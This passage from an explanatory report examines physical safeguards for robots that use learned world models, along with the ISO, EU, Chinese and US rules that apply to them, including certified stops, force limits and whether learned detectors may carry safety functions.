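These safeguards still need checking for shared causes of failure. A light curtain and a camera can fail together if one power supply feeds both and the curtain's controller doesn't stop the arm when power is lost. Adding a scanner achieves little if its signal goes through the planner's computer before it reaches the motors.

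### What stops and limits leave uncovered

A certified stop can spill the water, just as a safety filter's braking can. Even the deceleration in the gentler stop assumed above, from 1 m/s to rest in 0.3 seconds, would tilt the water's surface by about 19° if sustained, enough to spill a nearly full glass.

Force limits chosen to protect people don't protect fragile objects. A grip too weak to injure a hand may still crack a thin glass or let it slip, and a separation sensor wouldn't detect either problem. ISO's definition of harm and the definition of a hazard in the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements both leave out breakages that endanger nobody.

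The regulation does cover dropped objects that could hurt someone, and requires that a machine not drop a piece it is holding when the power fails. A spring-closed gripper can meet this requirement, but it could also keep a finger trapped. Engineers could add a manual release, but a person with one hand trapped would have to be able to reach it.

Cutting the power to a standing humanoid robot creates another danger, because the robot can fall. A fixed arm can lock its joints with brakes, but a robot on two legs normally has to keep moving its motors to stay upright. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company that is helping to write the new ISO standard, identifies loss of balance as a distinctive problem for safety design. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, so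 a humanoid standing next to someone can't simply switch off its legs. It may have to sit down or brace itself first, and the controls for that movement then become part of the safety function.

Limits also make robots less useful. An arm that must stop whenever someone comes within a metre can do little at a shared table, and an arm with a very low force limit can't lift a heavy pan. Operators may be tempted to disable a sensor that stops the robot too often, so a more restrictive safeguard isn't always safer.

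### Should learned components carry safety functions?

The best argument for giving learned components some safety functions is that simple sensors provide little information about the scene. A light curtain can't distinguish a hand from a sleeve or a serving trolley, so it stops the arm for all of them. A learned detector could let the arm continue when only the trolley crosses. It could also recognise dangers that no certified sensor detects, such as a glass about to tip over. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that affects a machine's safety.

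Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* illustrates the case against weaker safety rules with an imagined forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and brake. The system doesn't recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI caused the failure.

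Removing automatic braking would not make the forklift safer, since the driver would still have to react. The danger arises if the employer uses the system to justify higher speeds or the removal of other protection. Likewise, if a learned detector can only slow or stop the arm within limits that certified hardware enforces, a person whose hand it misses keeps the protection they already had. But a detector that can raise the speed limit whenever it finds nobody nearby needs to be as reliable as the safeguard it replaces, because missing a hand would remove that protection.

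This is a good rule for the arm, except that an unnecessary stop can spill a hot drink. Even a detector that can only stop the arm therefore needs a limit on false alarms and a way to stop the arm gently.

### Robot standards in December 2026

ISO 10218:2025 is the current international standard for industrial robots and the workplaces built around them. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* summarises the second part, which covers emergency and protective stops, speed limits, guarding, minimum separation distances and loss of power. These requirements are useful for a robot controlled by a world model because engineers can meet many of them without analysing the model.

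Standards for other types of robot are less complete. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers machines that balance actively, including legged robots, but only in industrial settings. Novanta dates the start of work on it to July 2025, and it was a committee draft in June 2026. According to the German standards body DIN, it excludes loads that are themselves potentially dangerous, such as acids or molten metal. The exclusion might also be relevant to a cup of very hot tea, though that isn't among the examples.

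ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which applies to robots in homes and public places, had reached its final draft by June 2026 and will replace the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. It addresses physical contact between people and robots, and is probably the standard that best fits an arm that serves drinks in a home.

In 2024, ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. It groups AI components by how far existing safety standards can be applied to them, but it sets no requirements. A later specification, TS 22440, is intended to set them.

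### European machinery and AI law

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive. It requires that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". A planner that uses a world model is part of the control system, and nobody can show that it never makes errors. The practical way to comply is to add protection that works when the planner is wrong. The regulation also treats emergency stop devices as a backup, so a manufacturer can't rely on them alone.

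Additional rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. Their controls must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and they must be correctable at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. This would partly meet Social Europe's demand for traceable failures, but the records are only for national authorities checking compliance, so a worker or safety representative has no right to them under this rule.

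When a safety component has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, the manufacturer can't assess it alone. The European Parliament lists such components among six categories that need third-party assessment. The same applies to safety systems of this kind built into a machine.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that it could mean only systems that continue to learn after sale, or also systems that learned during development and no longer change. Most machine learning in use, including the trained world models described here, is of the second kind. The requirement to assess hazards from a machine's intended evolution after sale fits the narrower meaning better, but the question remains open, so a manufacturer that sells a fixed, learned safety filter should find out early whether it needs a third-party assessment.

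Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, most of the AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk AI, which cover matters such as data quality, robustness and human oversight, no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
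| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as some biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements apply to AI in other regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

Social Europe criticises the change because it leaves AI safety functions in machines without equivalent AI-specific duties until 2028. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that supporters argued that sectors such as machinery already had strict rules and that a second set would add duplication and cost. Moving machinery to a separate law is not the only reason for the delay, since the high-risk requirements for other regulated products also start in August 2028. But machinery could get its requirements later than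 those products if the Commission misses its deadline, or the Commission could write weaker ones. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime.

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. A learned filter that prevents spills or collisions fits the first part. A world model used only for planning is harder to classify. Its purpose is to get the glass to the table, and according to the law's introduction, AI intended solely for automation or better performance has no safety function. But if a wrong prediction can make the arm hit someone, the second part of the definition could apply.

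The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. This exclusion probably covers many of the experimental robots in this field. A company that turned one into a product would have to meet requirements that did not apply to the original experiments.

### China, the United States and rules for world models

China has approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027 (Beijing Daily (北京日报), *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026). The standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. They require a one-armed grasp to succeed at least 90% of the time with rigid objects and 85% with objects that deform or break easily.

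These success rates are minimums, and a robot that just met the requirement for fragile objects could fail in 15 of 100 attempts. The speed limit gives more direct protection, although under the separation formula a robot may need about 0.7 metres to stop safely even at 0.5 m/s.

One of the six standards covers a platform for simulated tests, so that different companies' robots face the same scenes and rules. A separate Chinese standard, YD/T 6770—2026, has applied since 1 June 2026 and sets out how to test embodied AI in simulated and real environments (Guo 郭, 2026, *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善*). More rules are likely, since a draft government plan aims for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028 (Zhou 周, 2026, *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见*).

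The main US standard for industrial robots is ANSI/A3 R15.06, a voluntary national version of ISO 10218. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, has traditionally applied its general rules on workplace hazards to robots rather than a robot-specific standard.

The EU's provisions on machinery don't name world models, and neither do the published summaries of the ISO and Chinese standards. The Digital Omnibus lists AI technologies for organisations that want to assess high-risk systems. The list includes generative AI, systems that process images and video, and systems that learn from their environment, but has no separate entry for world models.

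The EU rules instead depend on how the model is used. A world model that plans movements is part of the machine's control system, and one inside a safety filter may count as a safety component. A model used only to train or test a policy never becomes part of the machine, so the Machinery Regulation sets no direct requirement for its accuracy. The manufacturer remains responsible for the finished robot, including any unsafe behaviour the simulated tests missed.
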